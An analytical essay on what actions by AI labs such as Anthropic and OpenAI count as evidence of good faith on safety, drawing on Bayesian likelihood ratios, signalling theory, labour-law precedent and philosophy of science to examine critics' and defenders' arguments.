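# Which actions by AI labs could count as evidence of good faith on safety

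## What good faith means and when an action is evidence of it

A small group of companies, known in the field as labs, builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Several of them warn the public about their own product, which is unusual for a business. In May 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Such warnings are about what is called catastrophic risk. A very capable model might, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or escape the control of the people who run it. These labs say they take the danger seriously, and that this is a reason to build the technology carefully themselves instead of leaving it to others.

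AI labs also have to make money. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* estimates that OpenAI kept about 30% of the revenue from GPT-5 after paying for the computing that ran it, and that the model's four months as a product were probably too short to recover its development cost. A lab in that position depends on investors and needs its next model soon, so a safety measure that delays a release by even a month is expensive. Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock-market listing at the start of June 2026 (Fortune, 2026). The filing adds public investors to the audience for anything the company says about itself.

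Sounding worried about safety can also benefit a lab. It attracts researchers who care about safety, reassures business customers and makes the lab look like a responsible partner to governments. A lab's warnings could therefore reflect sincere concern, self-interest or both, and an outsider can't tell which from the warnings alone.

### Four questions that people run together

Good faith on safety means sincerely holding the safety concern one states, and letting it change decisions when that is costly. Arguments about labs often mix this up with other matters. Four questions need to stay apart:

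1. Does the lab believe what it says about the risk?
2. Will it pay for that belief, in money, time or market position?
3. Is it competent at making its systems safe?
4. Is its strategy the right one?

A lab acts in good faith if it believes what it says about the risks and makes sacrifices to reduce them. Its competence and strategy are separate matters, and a lab can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. Suppose a lab's leaders are frightened of what they are building but release every model on schedule because a rival would otherwise get ahead. Nobody there has lied, but the lab lacks good faith in the sense used here, because a concern that never changes a decision protects no one. Sacrifice can also occur without belief, as when leaders who privately think catastrophe is science fiction pay for extensive testing because their largest customers insist on it.

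A lab can also be sincere without being competent. It may spend heavily on a safeguard that an amateur can bypass in a few hours. Or it may be sincere, commit resources and work carefully while following a mistaken plan, for instance if building dangerous systems in order to make them safe speeds up everyone else's work. A person who wants all such work to stop can hold this view of a lab without thinking anyone in it insincere.

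Critics seldom separate complaints about a company's strategy from complaints about what it believes. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist of a research group critical of the industry, makes both in AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. Khlaaf says that Anthropic has concentrated too much on possible catastrophes and too little on the harm that chatbots do now, for example through ordinary errors. That complaint is about strategy, and it could be entirely right even if the company's fear of catastrophe is real. Khlaaf also says that the company used a "veneer of safety" to market itself, which is a complaint about belief and needs different evidence.

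Good faith is also hard to attribute to a company because a company has no mind. When we say that a lab believes something, we mean that the people who control its decisions believe it, and it is not always obvious who those people are. In November 2023, for example, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board had the formal authority to do so, but Microsoft, an investor and supplier, and OpenAI's employees, whom it could not replace, got him reinstated. The Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* treats the episode as a sign that OpenAI may already have drifted far from its first commitments, though the staff may have had good reasons to side with Altman. Either way, the sincerity of the board's members would have been a poor guide to what the company did next.

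The same care is needed when treating employees' sincerity as evidence of their company's. In *What could be more topical on the EAF*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic of Anthropic asked its employees to say in advance what evidence would make them leave and in which circumstances they would regret having worked there. An employee could answer both questions well while the company behaved badly. Sincere employees are evidence of a sincere company only to the extent that an insincere one would have trouble hiring and keeping them. If a comfortable salary and interesting work are enough to keep sincere people at an insincere company, their presence is very weak evidence.

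### A precedent in labour law

American labour law has for decades required outsiders to judge whether a company is acting in good faith. An employer must bargain in good faith with the union its employees have chosen, but the statute says this duty "does not compel either party to agree to a proposal". An employer can therefore refuse what the union wants without breaking the law, and can break it even while sitting politely through months of meetings. The test is whether the employer wants an agreement, which is a fact about its state of mind.

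In *National Labor Relations Board v. Reed & Prince Mfg. Co* (1953), the First Circuit, a federal court of appeals, judged a company's good faith from the whole of its conduct. Reed & Prince, a manufacturer in Worcester, Massachusetts, met the steelworkers' union thirteen times between September 1950 and February 1951 and agreed to almost nothing. The court had to decide whether the company "went through the motions of negotiation as an elaborate pretense". The company had put off the first meeting until after Labor Day and had taken until October to supply all the wage data that the union requested in August. It would not copy into the contract a clause that the law already bound it to obey. Then, in the middle of the dispute, it announced a wage rise in a way that kept the union from taking credit for it. The court accepted the finding of the National Labor Relations Board, the agency that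 had first decided the case, that the company had bargained in bad faith.

The board admitted that the slow start, "standing alone, might be deemed equivocal", but found it telling alongside the company's other conduct. The board also wondered whether Reed & Prince would have delayed so long over a business contract or a bank loan that it wanted. Anyone can apply a similar test to a lab by asking whether it treats the promised date of a safety report as it treats the date of a product launch. The board was also skeptical of the company's one real concession, a raise of ten cents an hour. Wages were rising everywhere at the time, so a company that didn't want an agreement would have offered the raise too.

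The NLRB's guidance for employers, *Bargaining in good faith with employees' union representative*, prohibits "surface" bargaining but permits hard bargaining, as long as the employer is really trying to reach an agreement. Labor Relations Update (2021) describes a case in which an administrative law judge found bad faith, but a board majority reversed the judge and dismissed the complaint because tough proposals alone do not prove an unwillingness to agree. By the same reasoning, a lab that opposes a particular bill or declines to stop work when critics ask has not yet shown bad faith, though it may have shown bad judgement. The reversal also shows that competent people can reach opposite conclusions from the same record.

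The comparison has limits. Courts infer motive from circumstantial evidence, as a later appeals court repeated in *National Labor Relations Board v. Texas Coca-Cola Bottling Company*, but they can compel people to supply some of it. For example, a vice president of Reed & Prince conceded under cross-examination that the company had never told the union its final position on pensions and insurance. Outsiders can seldom question a lab's executives or directors under oath. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which a jury decided against him in May 2026, was an exception. Fortune reported that former board members testified there about being misled by Altman. The public mostly has to rely on what labs publish, what former employees reveal and what anyone can see.

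### The likelihood ratio

Answering the board's question about the bank loan means comparing two probabilities. The likelihood ratio of an action is the probability that a lab acting in good faith would take it, divided by the probability that a lab not acting in good faith would take it. A ratio above 1 counts in the lab's favour, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 means the action is not evidence either way, however admirable it is.

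For example, an observer might start out 50% confident that a lab is acting in good faith. If a lab acting in good faith would take some action with probability 0.6, and a lab that isn't would take it with probability 0.3, the likelihood ratio is 2. Among 200 labs, half of each kind, 60 of the labs acting in good faith would take the action, and so would 30 of the others. Of the 90 labs that take it, 60 are acting in good faith, so seeing the action should raise the observer's confidence to about 67%. Of the 110 that don't, 40 are acting in good faith, so not seeing it should lower the observer's confidence to about 36%.

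The two results have to balance. The chance of seeing the action at all is 90 in 200, or 0.45, and the chance of not seeing it is 0.55. The average of the two possible beliefs, weighted by those chances, is 0.45 × 66.7% + 0.55 × 36.4%, which comes to 30% + 20%, the 50% that the observer started from. This is no accident of the numbers. Write G for good faith and A for the action, and the laws of probability require that

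P(G) = P(A) × P(G | A) + P(not A) × P(G | not A).

If an action would raise belief in a lab's good faith, its absence must lower it, because the starting belief is an average of what one would believe after seeing the action and after seeing its absence. Somebody who would think better of a lab for publishing the results of a dangerous-capability test has to think at least slightly worse of a lab that had such results and kept them back. This applies only if the lab had the chance to act. A company that has never built a dangerous model has had no occasion to withhold one, so its failure to do so is not evidence of its good or bad faith.

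The rise and the fall can differ in size, as three kinds of action show. In each case the observer starts at 50%.

| Probability in good faith | Probability otherwise | Likelihood ratio | Belief if the lab acts | Belief if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 67% | 36% |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 1.06 | 51% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 | 91% | 48% |

Nearly every lab does things like putting a page about responsible AI on its website. If a sincere lab does this with probability 0.9 and an insincere lab with probability 0.85, seeing the page raises belief that a lab is sincere from 50% to only about 51%. A missing page is more informative, because hardly any lab leaves it out. A lab that makes a rare sacrifice, with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.01, deserves a great deal of credit. But most sincere labs never make one, so its absence is only weak evidence against a lab, and critics who cite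 it probably give it too much weight.

People who agree on these figures may still disagree about the lab because they started with different beliefs. With a likelihood ratio of 2, an observer who starts at 10% should end at about 18%, and one who starts at 90% should end at about 95%. More evidence would eventually bring them together if each piece is independent. Three independent actions with a ratio of 2 each would take the undecided observer from 50% to 89%. But if one public-relations plan produced all three, the second and third add almost nothing to the first. Labs often announce safety measures in bundles, so the number of measures is a poor guide to how strong the evidence is.

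These probabilities are judgements, not figures anyone can look up. The probability for labs that lack good faith is harder to estimate because it covers both leaders who do not believe in the risk and leaders who believe in it but will not make sacrifices to reduce it, and those two groups may behave quite differently. Anyone who writes the numbers down at least has to say what an insincere lab would have done in the same position, a step that both accusers and defenders tend to skip.

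### Cheap talk

Most of what labs tell the public about safety is what economists call cheap talk. *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) describes this as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication". Even a sincere statement is cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it.

Whether such talk carries information depends on what the speaker wants. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain this with a job applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability, and an employer, Rayco, which does not. Rayco has one demanding job and one undemanding job. If Sally would be happy only in the job that suits her, she has no reason to lie, and Rayco can ask her. If the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability, she will always claim high ability, and Rayco will learn nothing from the claim. In a middle case, Sally would like to exaggerate a little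 but would hate to land in a job far beyond her. Rayco can then learn something rough from what she says, such as whether her ability is high or low.

Sincere and insincere labs both want the public to think they care about safety, so the likelihood ratio of "we take safety seriously" must be very near 1. More specific statements can be better evidence, because an insincere company wants to exaggerate only up to a point. For example, it is awkward for a company to tell customers and legislators that its own product gave useful help with a dangerous task, and doing so invites regulation. Some critics reply that frightening claims also advertise how powerful the product is. This is a fair objection, and it lowers the ratio, though not necessarily to 1.

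Farrell and Rabin also warn against the opposite mistake of treating all talk as noise. Doing so is always logically consistent, but they consider it an absurd way to treat people with whom one shares a language and some interests. They advise starting from the ordinary meaning of the words and then asking why the speaker would want one to believe them.

The philosopher Sarita Rosenstock applies this way of thinking to AI companies in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023). Rosenstock's central claim is that declarations of ethical commitment signal ethical intent only if they reliably accompany ethical behaviour across the industry, which outsiders have to check. Rosenstock suggests asking how hard it would be to send a given signal without doing what it stands for, and warns that once people start rewarding a signal, companies learn to produce it for the reward. Rosenstock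 also notes that companies do not choose which of their actions outsiders will interpret. A budget, or a promise quietly removed from a website, can reveal more than a press release because it was not designed to make an impression.

### Costly signals

When talk is not evidence of sincerity, a speaker can try to do something that a pretender would not. A costly signal is a statement or action whose cost makes it less likely to come from someone insincere. The classic model is in the economist Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), where the signal is education. Workers in one group produce 1 unit of value for an employer and workers in the other produce 2, but the employer cannot tell them apart when hiring. Schooling does not make anyone more productive in the model, but it is harder for the less productive group. A quantity *y* of schooling costs that group *y* and the more productive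 group only *y*/2.

Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of schooling and 1 to everybody else. A less productive worker who gets the schooling earns 2, pays 1.5 for it and is left with 0.5, which is worse than skipping school and earning 1. A more productive worker earns 2, pays 0.75 and is left with 1.25, which is better. So only the more productive workers go to school, and the employer's belief about what schooling means turns out to be correct. The same is true for any requirement between 1 and 2 units. If the requirement is below 1, everyone goes to school and a diploma doesn't distinguish the more productive workers from the rest, and if it is above 2, nobody goes.

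In Spence's model, an employer learns how productive each worker is some time after hiring and can correct a mistaken belief about diplomas. People watching AI labs have only a few labs to learn from and never find out whether each one is sincere. A mistaken belief about how insincere labs behave can therefore persist for a long time.

Political scientists used the same idea to explain how governments make threats and promises believable. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two methods. Leaders can tie their hands by making a public commitment that voters will punish them for abandoning, or they can sink costs by doing something that is expensive whatever happens next, such as mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, nobody bluffs with either kind of signal. He added that some real crises don't fit this result, and that the reason was a puzzle.

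Kai Quek, a political scientist in Hong Kong, noticed that these two methods cover only two of four possible combinations. A cost can fall now or later, and it may or may not depend on whether the sender keeps its word. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) described the other two combinations, which he called installment costs and reducible costs. *Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023) applied all four mechanisms to AI. It was written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, while Helen Toner was a member of OpenAI's board. The paper describes a costly signal as one where the sender incurs a cost if it backs down or fails to deliver. Strictly speaking, that fits only some of the paper's examples, because a sunk cost is gone whether or not the sender backs down.

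Tying hands means making a public promise that would be embarrassing or damaging to break. One example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which made the development of more capable models conditional on stated safeguards. The lab suffers only if it breaks the promise and somebody punishes it. In Fearon's account, voters do this. It is less clear who would punish a lab, since no law enforces a voluntary commitment and most customers have never read one. A lab may also be able to rewrite the promise before it has to act on it, and the easier that is, the closer the promise comes to cheap talk.

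A sunk cost is one that the lab pays at the start and cannot recover. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for months before releasing it in March 2023 and described the work in a document called a system card. OpenAI could not recover the staff time and computing it had used, whatever it did next. Permanent testing facilities are also sunk costs.

Installment costs fall in the future, and the sender bears them whether or not anybody challenges it. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner give the example of Anthropic, which lost revenue by holding back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similar product. Quek distinguishes future costs that the sender can't avoid, like the upkeep of a building that would be more expensive to demolish, from those it can stop paying. A lab's pledge to give safety researchers a share of its computing power every year is an avoidable cost, and the lab has spent nothing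 on the day it announces the pledge. Such a pledge needs something else to support it, such as a contract or a public account of the payments.

Reducible costs come at the start too, but the sender can recover them through its later behaviour. The CSET paper's example is investment in more interpretable models, whose inner workings people can inspect. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both employ teams to research this. A lab that goes on to examine its models closely benefits more from this spending than a lab that never meant to. But the same research may also help to build a better product, in which case both kinds of lab recover their money.

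Most real signals mix these types. A military base abroad, in Quek's illustration, is a sunk cost to build and an installment cost to maintain, and a lab's safety team is similar. In December 2017, Quek tested each mechanism separately by having 1,707 American adults read about a country that threatened war over territory and rate how likely it was to carry out the threat. The signal had cost the country 0, 2 or 10 on a scale up to "extremely costly". For sunk, tied-hands and installment costs, a cost of 2 made the threat no more credible than a cost of 0, while a cost of 10 made it much more credible. Only reducible costs made the threat more credible even when they were low. The experiment measures what convinces survey respondents in an invented crisis, not who is telling the truth. Still, it suggests that the public will give a lab little credit for small sacrifices, including some that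 are informative.

### Why cost alone is not enough

To be evidence of good faith, an action must demand more of an insincere lab than of a sincere one, or benefit the insincere lab less. A larger sacrifice is not necessarily stronger evidence. In Spence's model, if schooling had been equally hard for both groups, all the workers would have made the same choice, and the employer would have learned nothing from a diploma, however hard it was to earn. Spence called the difference in difficulty between the groups "a critical assumption".

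Suppose a safety measure costs a lab $100 million and brings in $120 million through better recruits, calmer customers and friendlier officials. Any sensible company would adopt it, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 despite the expense. Now suppose the measure brings in only $30 million, and that a sincere lab would pay $90 million for the reduction in risk itself, which an insincere lab values at nothing. The sincere lab would come out $20 million ahead and the insincere lab would lose $70 million, so only the sincere lab would adopt it. If the cost rises to $150 million, neither lab will pay, and an observer learns nothing from a refusal. As in Spence's model, the measure works as a signal only if it costs more than its commercial return but less than that return plus what safety is worth to a sincere lab.

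Much of the dispute over particular actions is about whether the lab made a sacrifice that an insincere company would not have made. Defenders point to what the lab gave up, while critics point to what it gained. Outsiders usually can't measure either precisely, and CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* cautions that companies may not count costs as governments do. A lab that withholds a product that did not work has given up very little. A lab that asks for strict regulation may be accepting a burden, or may be hoping that the burden will crush its smaller rivals. Both actions can look like sacrifices, so an observer has to ask what an insincere company would have gained by doing the same.

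The calculation also explains why an action that a lab never advertised deserves extra weight when it comes to light. If the lab meant nobody to know, it had no reputation to gain and must have accepted the downsides for some other reason. Letting outsiders look for problems can also be evidence of good faith, because an inspection is riskier for a company that has something to hide.

### The camps

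Several groups make these judgements in public, and much of their disagreement is about what an insincere lab would do. Their members overlap, and the descriptions are only rough:

- Advocates of a pause think that no company should be building more capable systems at present, whatever its motives.
- Safety researchers who work with labs expect to achieve more through access and persuasion than through opposition from outside.
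- Critics focused on present harms and corporate power think that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from the damage AI companies do now.
- Opponents of AI regulation suspect regulatory capture, in which leading firms shape the rules for their own advantage.
- Lab staff who defend their employer argue that somebody will build this technology, and that the world is safer if careful people are among the first.

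## How criticism and defence become immune to evidence

People in several of these camps sometimes hold a view of a lab that nothing the lab did could change. Such a view is an unfalsifiable account of the lab's motives, and it comes in a hostile version and a friendly one. The critic argues:

1. Labs want profit and power.
2. Every safety measure also brings good publicity, which serves profit and power.
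3. Therefore no safety measure tells us anything about whether a lab cares about safety.

The defender argues:

1. A careful lab has influence only if it stays at the frontier, among the companies with the most capable models.
2. Each compromise the lab makes protects that position.
3. Therefore no compromise counts against the lab.

Hardly anyone states either argument this baldly, but parts of both are common. A commenter under the post *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* called it "a very common take" that labs warn of extinction because the warning is good for business. Matuschak's *Anthropic*, a page of notes on the company's stated views, quotes a critic who summed up its plan as being the good guys and having "a seat at the table when AI gets really dangerous". Many supporters would accept the part about the seat at the table. The conclusions of both arguments are tempting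 because their premises are at least partly true.

### Explaining and predicting

The philosopher Karl Popper saw a similar fault in Alfred Adler's psychology. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), he imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. A follower of Adler could explain both by feelings of inferiority, since each man needed to prove his daring, one by committing a crime and the other by attempting a rescue. Popper objected that a theory that fits whatever people do rules nothing out. He contrasted it with Einstein's theory of gravity, which predicted how much the sun would bend starlight, so measurements during the 1919 eclipse could have refuted it.

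Suppose a lab discovers a serious failure in one of its models. If it publishes a report, a critic can say that it is trying to win trust, and if it hides the failure, that it is protecting its brand. Both explanations are plausible, but the critic can't have expected both outcomes, because the probabilities of everything the lab might do must add up to 1. The lab could publish at once, publish only after a journalist asks, or never publish. A critic who would find all three equally natural has in effect given each a probability of one third. If a lab acting in good faith would publish at once with probability 0.6, then prompt publication has a likelihood ratio of 1.8 in favour of good faith, however neatly the critic explains it afterwards. Defenders make the same mistake when they treat a delayed release as proof of care and an on-time release as proof of competitive pressure.

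Popper wanted theories that a single observation could refute. Claims about a lab's motives rarely meet that standard, because a lab can occasionally act better or worse than its motives would suggest. Such a claim can still be tested if some possible action would be less likely under it than under a rival claim, and if the people who hold it name that action before the lab chooses.

### Where the critic's argument fails

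Labs want profit, but they may want other things too. Not all safety measures bring good publicity, since some go unnoticed and others embarrass the company. Even if they all did, they could still be evidence of good faith, because a sincere lab has the same selfish motive as an insincere one and a concern for safety as well. Suppose publicity alone would lead an insincere lab to fund a safety team with probability 0.5, and both motives together would lead a sincere lab to do so with probability 0.8. A sincere lab is then 1.6 times as likely to fund the team, so the funding is some evidence of sincerity. The ratio falls to 1 only if publicity alone is enough to ensure the funding.

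A commentary quoted in White's *Activity tagged "Anthropic"* credits the company with "perfect alignment between talent and mission and business". To the extent that this is true, most of what Anthropic does will look the same whether its leaders care about the mission or the business. Observers learn about the leaders' motives mainly when the mission and the business call for different actions.

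The critic can make a better argument by starting from a low estimate. A company that needs billions of dollars from investors has strong reasons to talk about safety and weak reasons to pay for it, and many companies in other industries have broken similar promises. Someone who therefore starts at 2% should move only to about 4% after an action with a ratio of 2. This person is still responding to the evidence, although such a small change can look like a refusal to consider it. Five independent actions of the same strength would raise the estimate to about 40%, whereas someone who gives every action a ratio of 1 would stay at 2% after any number of them.

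Some critics do change their minds. The blogger awestover wrote that they had been too critical of Anthropic in the past, citing the company's "expensive signalling" about safety, its safety culture, and the number of safety-conscious people who work there.

### Where the defender's argument fails

How much a lab's influence depends on being at the frontier is a matter of degree. Even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), allows in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a company that isn't in the lead can still pull others towards better practices, only less powerfully. If so, anyone who defends a compromise as necessary for influence has to say how much influence it saved. Dropping a test that would have delayed a release by a week is hard to justify by the need to remain a leading company.

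The larger mistake is again in the last step. A sincere lab may have had a good reason to compromise, but an insincere lab would have made the same compromise, usually with less hesitation. Suppose a sincere lab is 80% as likely as an insincere one to make such a compromise. One compromise should then barely change an observer's estimate of the probability that the lab is sincere, but ten independent compromises should lower it from 50% to about 10%. If a single cause, such as one desperate round of fundraising, explains all ten, they are much weaker evidence.

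A lab that builds up influence for an emergency must eventually use it. Until then, its record will look just like that of a lab that only wanted influence. One commenter on LessWrong, a forum where much of the argument about AI risk takes place, defended Anthropic by saying that safety measures had never mattered yet, so its leaders had good reason not to care about the inconsequential ones. That may be right, but anyone who makes this defence should also say when the measures will begin to matter, because otherwise the same defence can be used indefinitely.

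Defenders have a stronger argument when they point to constraints that outsiders cannot see. A lab may be unable to explain a decision because of a contract, a security weakness or a private negotiation with a government. An Anthropic employee answering critics in 2025 mentioned having a lot of non-public information that pointed in very different directions from the published record. Such testimony deserves some weight, though another commenter fairly replied that without details it amounted to a request to defer. Defenders can allow for hidden constraints by deciding beforehand how common they probably are. A defender who thinks that such constraints excuse a third of a lab's disappointing decisions can't then use them to excuse every one.

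### Repairing a theory

Popper's demand runs into a problem that the physicist Pierre Duhem had described in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906). No experiment tests a hypothesis in isolation. To derive a prediction from it, a physicist also has to make other assumptions, such as that the instruments work and that nothing is disturbing them. When the prediction fails, logic does not determine whether to give up the hypothesis or one of those assumptions. W. V. Quine extended the point in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), arguing that people can keep any statement if they change enough of their other beliefs. Similarly, the belief that a lab is sincere yields a prediction about a release date only when combined with assumptions about what rivals are doing, how much money is left and what the tests showed. If the prediction fails, a defender can always blame one of those assumptions.

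Doing so can be legitimate. By the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory, proposed an unseen planet and calculated its position, and in 1846 astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of it. Le Verrier later tried the same explanation for Mercury's orbit. Astronomers looked for his proposed planet, Vulcan, for decades but never found it, because this time Newton's theory was wrong.

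Imre Lakatos built a theory of science around cases like these in *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970). He argued that scientists protect a hard core of claims by adjusting a belt of auxiliary assumptions around it. A research programme is progressive as long as the adjustments predict new facts and some of the predictions come true. It degenerates when the adjustments only account for facts that others have already found.

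The same test works on excuses and accusations. If a lab skipped a safety test because a rival was about to release a model, we would expect it to return to the full test when no rival is close. If a lab set up a safety team only for publicity, we would expect the team to shrink once journalists lose interest, and the lab to do little safety work that it doesn't announce. Anyone who offers one of these explanations is also committed to its prediction. The more excuses a defence relies on, the less likely they are all to be true. Three unrelated excuses that each have an even chance of being true have a one in eight chance of all being true.

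Lakatos set no deadline for abandoning a degenerating research programme, and he thought a scientist could reasonably stay with one while admitting its poor record. A critic or defender of an AI lab may do the same, but people usually leave out the admission.

### When an action deserves almost no weight

It is sometimes right for a critic to ignore a safety measure or for a defender to ignore a compromise. Nearly every company will do what an enforced law requires, or what would make money even for a company indifferent to safety, whatever its leaders believe. An announcement is also very weak evidence until somebody can check it.

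Selective disclosure is a less obvious case. Suppose a sincere lab's model would pass a type of safety test with probability 0.6, because the lab has worked on the problem, and an insincere lab's model would pass with probability 0.3. If both labs name one test in advance and publish the result, the sincere lab is twice as likely to report a pass. Now suppose each lab runs ten independent tests in private and publishes only a pass. The sincere lab will almost certainly have at least one pass to publish, but the insincere lab will too with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. The sincere lab is then only about 1.03 times as likely to report a pass, so the published result is almost no evidence of sincerity, even if it is accurate.

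Nearly every lab has a page about responsible AI, so having one is almost no evidence of good faith, though lacking one would be considerable evidence against it. But a critic who would have attacked a lab for having no safety policy can only call its policy weak evidence, not worthless evidence.

### The "moderate accelerationists"

We can try these distinctions on an essay posted to LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum in 2025. Its author argued that the researchers who left OpenAI to start Anthropic had been "moderate accelerationists" from the beginning. According to the essay, they quickly scaled up OpenAI's early GPT models in the name of safety, then founded a competitor that raced on capability. The author thought each move shortened the time left to prepare for very powerful AI so much "that no other actions taken could compensate".

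Taken literally, this is a claim about consequences, though it sounds like the critic's unfalsifiable account and readers could easily use it as one. A driver who causes a terrible accident may never make up for it, but years of careful driving afterwards are still evidence about the driver's character. The author wrote, "I don't deny the researchers' commitment". Someone could therefore accept the whole essay and still think that Anthropic's founders were sincere.

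The claim about consequences is open to ordinary argument. Citing a book by the journalist Karen Hao, the author pointed out that Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on ten thousand chips when a few dozen counted as large, and that Google's executives held back from a comparable effort until ChatGPT alarmed them. The author guessed that OpenAI's existence had brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. If Google or a Chinese company would have built one a few months later anyway, the damage was much smaller. One commenter thought it was better for GPT-3 and GPT-4 to come out sooner. Another argued that people overrate the value of small delays, and that keeping safety-minded researchers away from the frontier would leave the work to colleagues who care less about safety.

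The essay comes closer to an unfalsifiable account when its author discusses motives. The author observed that Amodei often warns about job losses from AI but had not raised the danger of authoritarianism in the United States. The author suggested, without much confidence, that the first warning helps Anthropic and the second would hurt it, because the company sells to American defence and intelligence agencies. This conjecture is reasonable, but it was made after the facts were known, so its value depends on what it predicts. It implies that Anthropic will avoid an expensive quarrel with its own government over surveillance, so such a quarrel would be evidence against the conjecture.

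An Anthropic employee answered the essay without going through its claims one by one, but wrote that "if any of my written lines were crossed, I'd quit". Asked what the lines were, the employee gave a sample, which included concluding that Anthropic was bad for the world on balance and losing confidence in its leaders' integrity. The employee would also quit if the company severely or wilfully violated its Responsible Scaling Policy or misled the public about it, or if the trust that elects most of the board were abolished without a good replacement. The employee had written these lines down before joining, or when the topic first came up.

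Writing the lines down early distinguishes a prediction from an excuse made afterwards, but outsiders still can't learn much from them. The full list is private, and only the abolition of the trust is an event that a stranger could recognise without sharing the employee's judgement. A test came in 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed its original promise to pause. When a reader asked why this was not a violation, the employee, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, replied that "updating and violating a policy are completely different actions", and that the new version was a better response to the situation because following the old one would not have led to good outcomes.

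The distinction is correct, but that line protects against little, because leaders who can rewrite a policy before it binds them never need to violate it. Another commenter similarly objected that most people had understood the policy as a promise not to do certain things, not as a promise to announce a change of mind first. Hatfield-Dodds did give examples of what would count, including knowingly misleading content in a risk report and retaliation against someone who reported a breach. These examples make the position falsifiable, but a merely prudent company would avoid these things too, so the fact that nobody has caught Anthropic doing them is weak evidence of good faith. Hatfield-Dodds added that a bad enough rewrite might still cross one of the other lines, but whether it does depends on one person's judgement of what is bad enough.

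### Does a critic have to name a standard?

Later in 2025 Mikhail Samin published a LessWrong post, *Anthropic is untrustworthy*, which accused the company's leaders of misleading people and working to weaken regulation. One commenter, who disclosed owning a large stake in OpenAI, agreed that the post had collected real evidence but called its headline "an extremely low-resolution claim" and asked whom Anthropic was being compared with. The commenter argued that a good critic names a standard of behaviour, compares the company with it, and asks whether leaders who contradicted themselves had deceived people or changed their minds. Samin replied that a simple verdict on a complicated organisation can be true. He also repeated the commenter's sentences with the target changed, to show that the comment failed its own test.

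Other readers thought the argument about intent missed the point. In their view, if Anthropic had made explicit statements and gone back on them, people knew enough to decide whether to rely on its next promise. They were right for that purpose, because anyone can report that a company broke its word without defining a standard of trustworthiness or settling why the company did it.

Inferring a motive takes more evidence, and it is fair to ask for a comparison before accepting such an inference. Samin held that where Anthropic had behaved somewhat better than its rivals, this was "fully explained by having to maintain a good image internally", because the company needs employees who care about safety. By saying "fully", Samin turns a sensible hypothesis into the critic's unfalsifiable account. Pressure from staff probably explains some of the better behaviour. If it explains all of it, Anthropic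 should behave no better than its rivals where its employees can't see, and should get worse once it depends on them less. Someone with access could make both comparisons.

The post also contains the beginnings of a better test. Samin wrote that the leaders' positions "consistently shift in OpenAI's direction". People who change their minds because of evidence should sometimes adopt a less profitable view than the one they gave up. Suppose competition is so severe that even honest leaders revise in the profitable direction 70% of the time, while leaders who follow profit do so 95% of the time. The probability of six profitable revisions in a row would be about 12% for the honest leaders and 74% for the others, a ratio of 0.16. These figures are invented, and the calculation works only if the critic counts every revision, including those that weaken the criticism. Publishing only the damning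 cases would be selective in the same way as the lab's use of its ten private tests.

Part of the quarrel came from offering readers only two possibilities, that leaders were devoted or that they were deceitful. One commenter found a coordinated deception very unlikely, since Anthropic employs many people of the sort who had quit OpenAI in protest. The commenter suggested watching for the more ordinary case of well-meaning leaders who hold convenient beliefs, report events in flattering ways and lose track of things in a large organisation. Samin agreed that this was closer to what the post had meant. Self-deceiving leaders would pass a test of whether they believe their own statements, so an observer would have to look at what they do when acting on those statements requires a sacrifice.

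### What would count against the race to the top

Amodei defends Anthropic's place at the frontier with what he calls the race to the top. He argues that other companies can copy safety methods once Anthropic publishes them, and that good practices attract good employees, so competitors have to match the practices to compete for staff. He says he has asked new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. He admits that leading the field also speeds it up, and that Anthropic has made many mistakes, but concludes that "our track record validates the overall strategy".

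A defence of Anthropic becomes unfalsifiable when a supporter counts every outcome in the company's favour. If competitors copy Anthropic, the supporter can say its strategy is working, and if they don't, that the world needs a careful company even more. The supporter can treat a commercial lead as a source of influence, and the loss of that lead as evidence of what Anthropic was willing to give up. The strategy can still be tested, because influence on competitors should have observable effects. If it works, competitors should adopt practices that Anthropic adopted first more often than comparable ones it never adopted, and they should do so before any law requires it. Anthropic should also seldom drop a practice because others failed to follow.

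The evidence on these points is mixed. Anthropic published its scaling policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published theirs. But the British government had also asked leading companies to describe such policies before its AI safety summit that autumn, so competition for staff isn't the only explanation. The "moderate accelerationists" essay accepts that Anthropic's example spread but counts this as a harm, arguing that weak voluntary policies took the place of proper regulation. Hatfield-Dodds said one reason for the 2026 rewrite was that several competing developers had made only minimal safety commitments. That was a disappointing result for a race to the top nearly two and a half years after the first policy, at least among those competitors.

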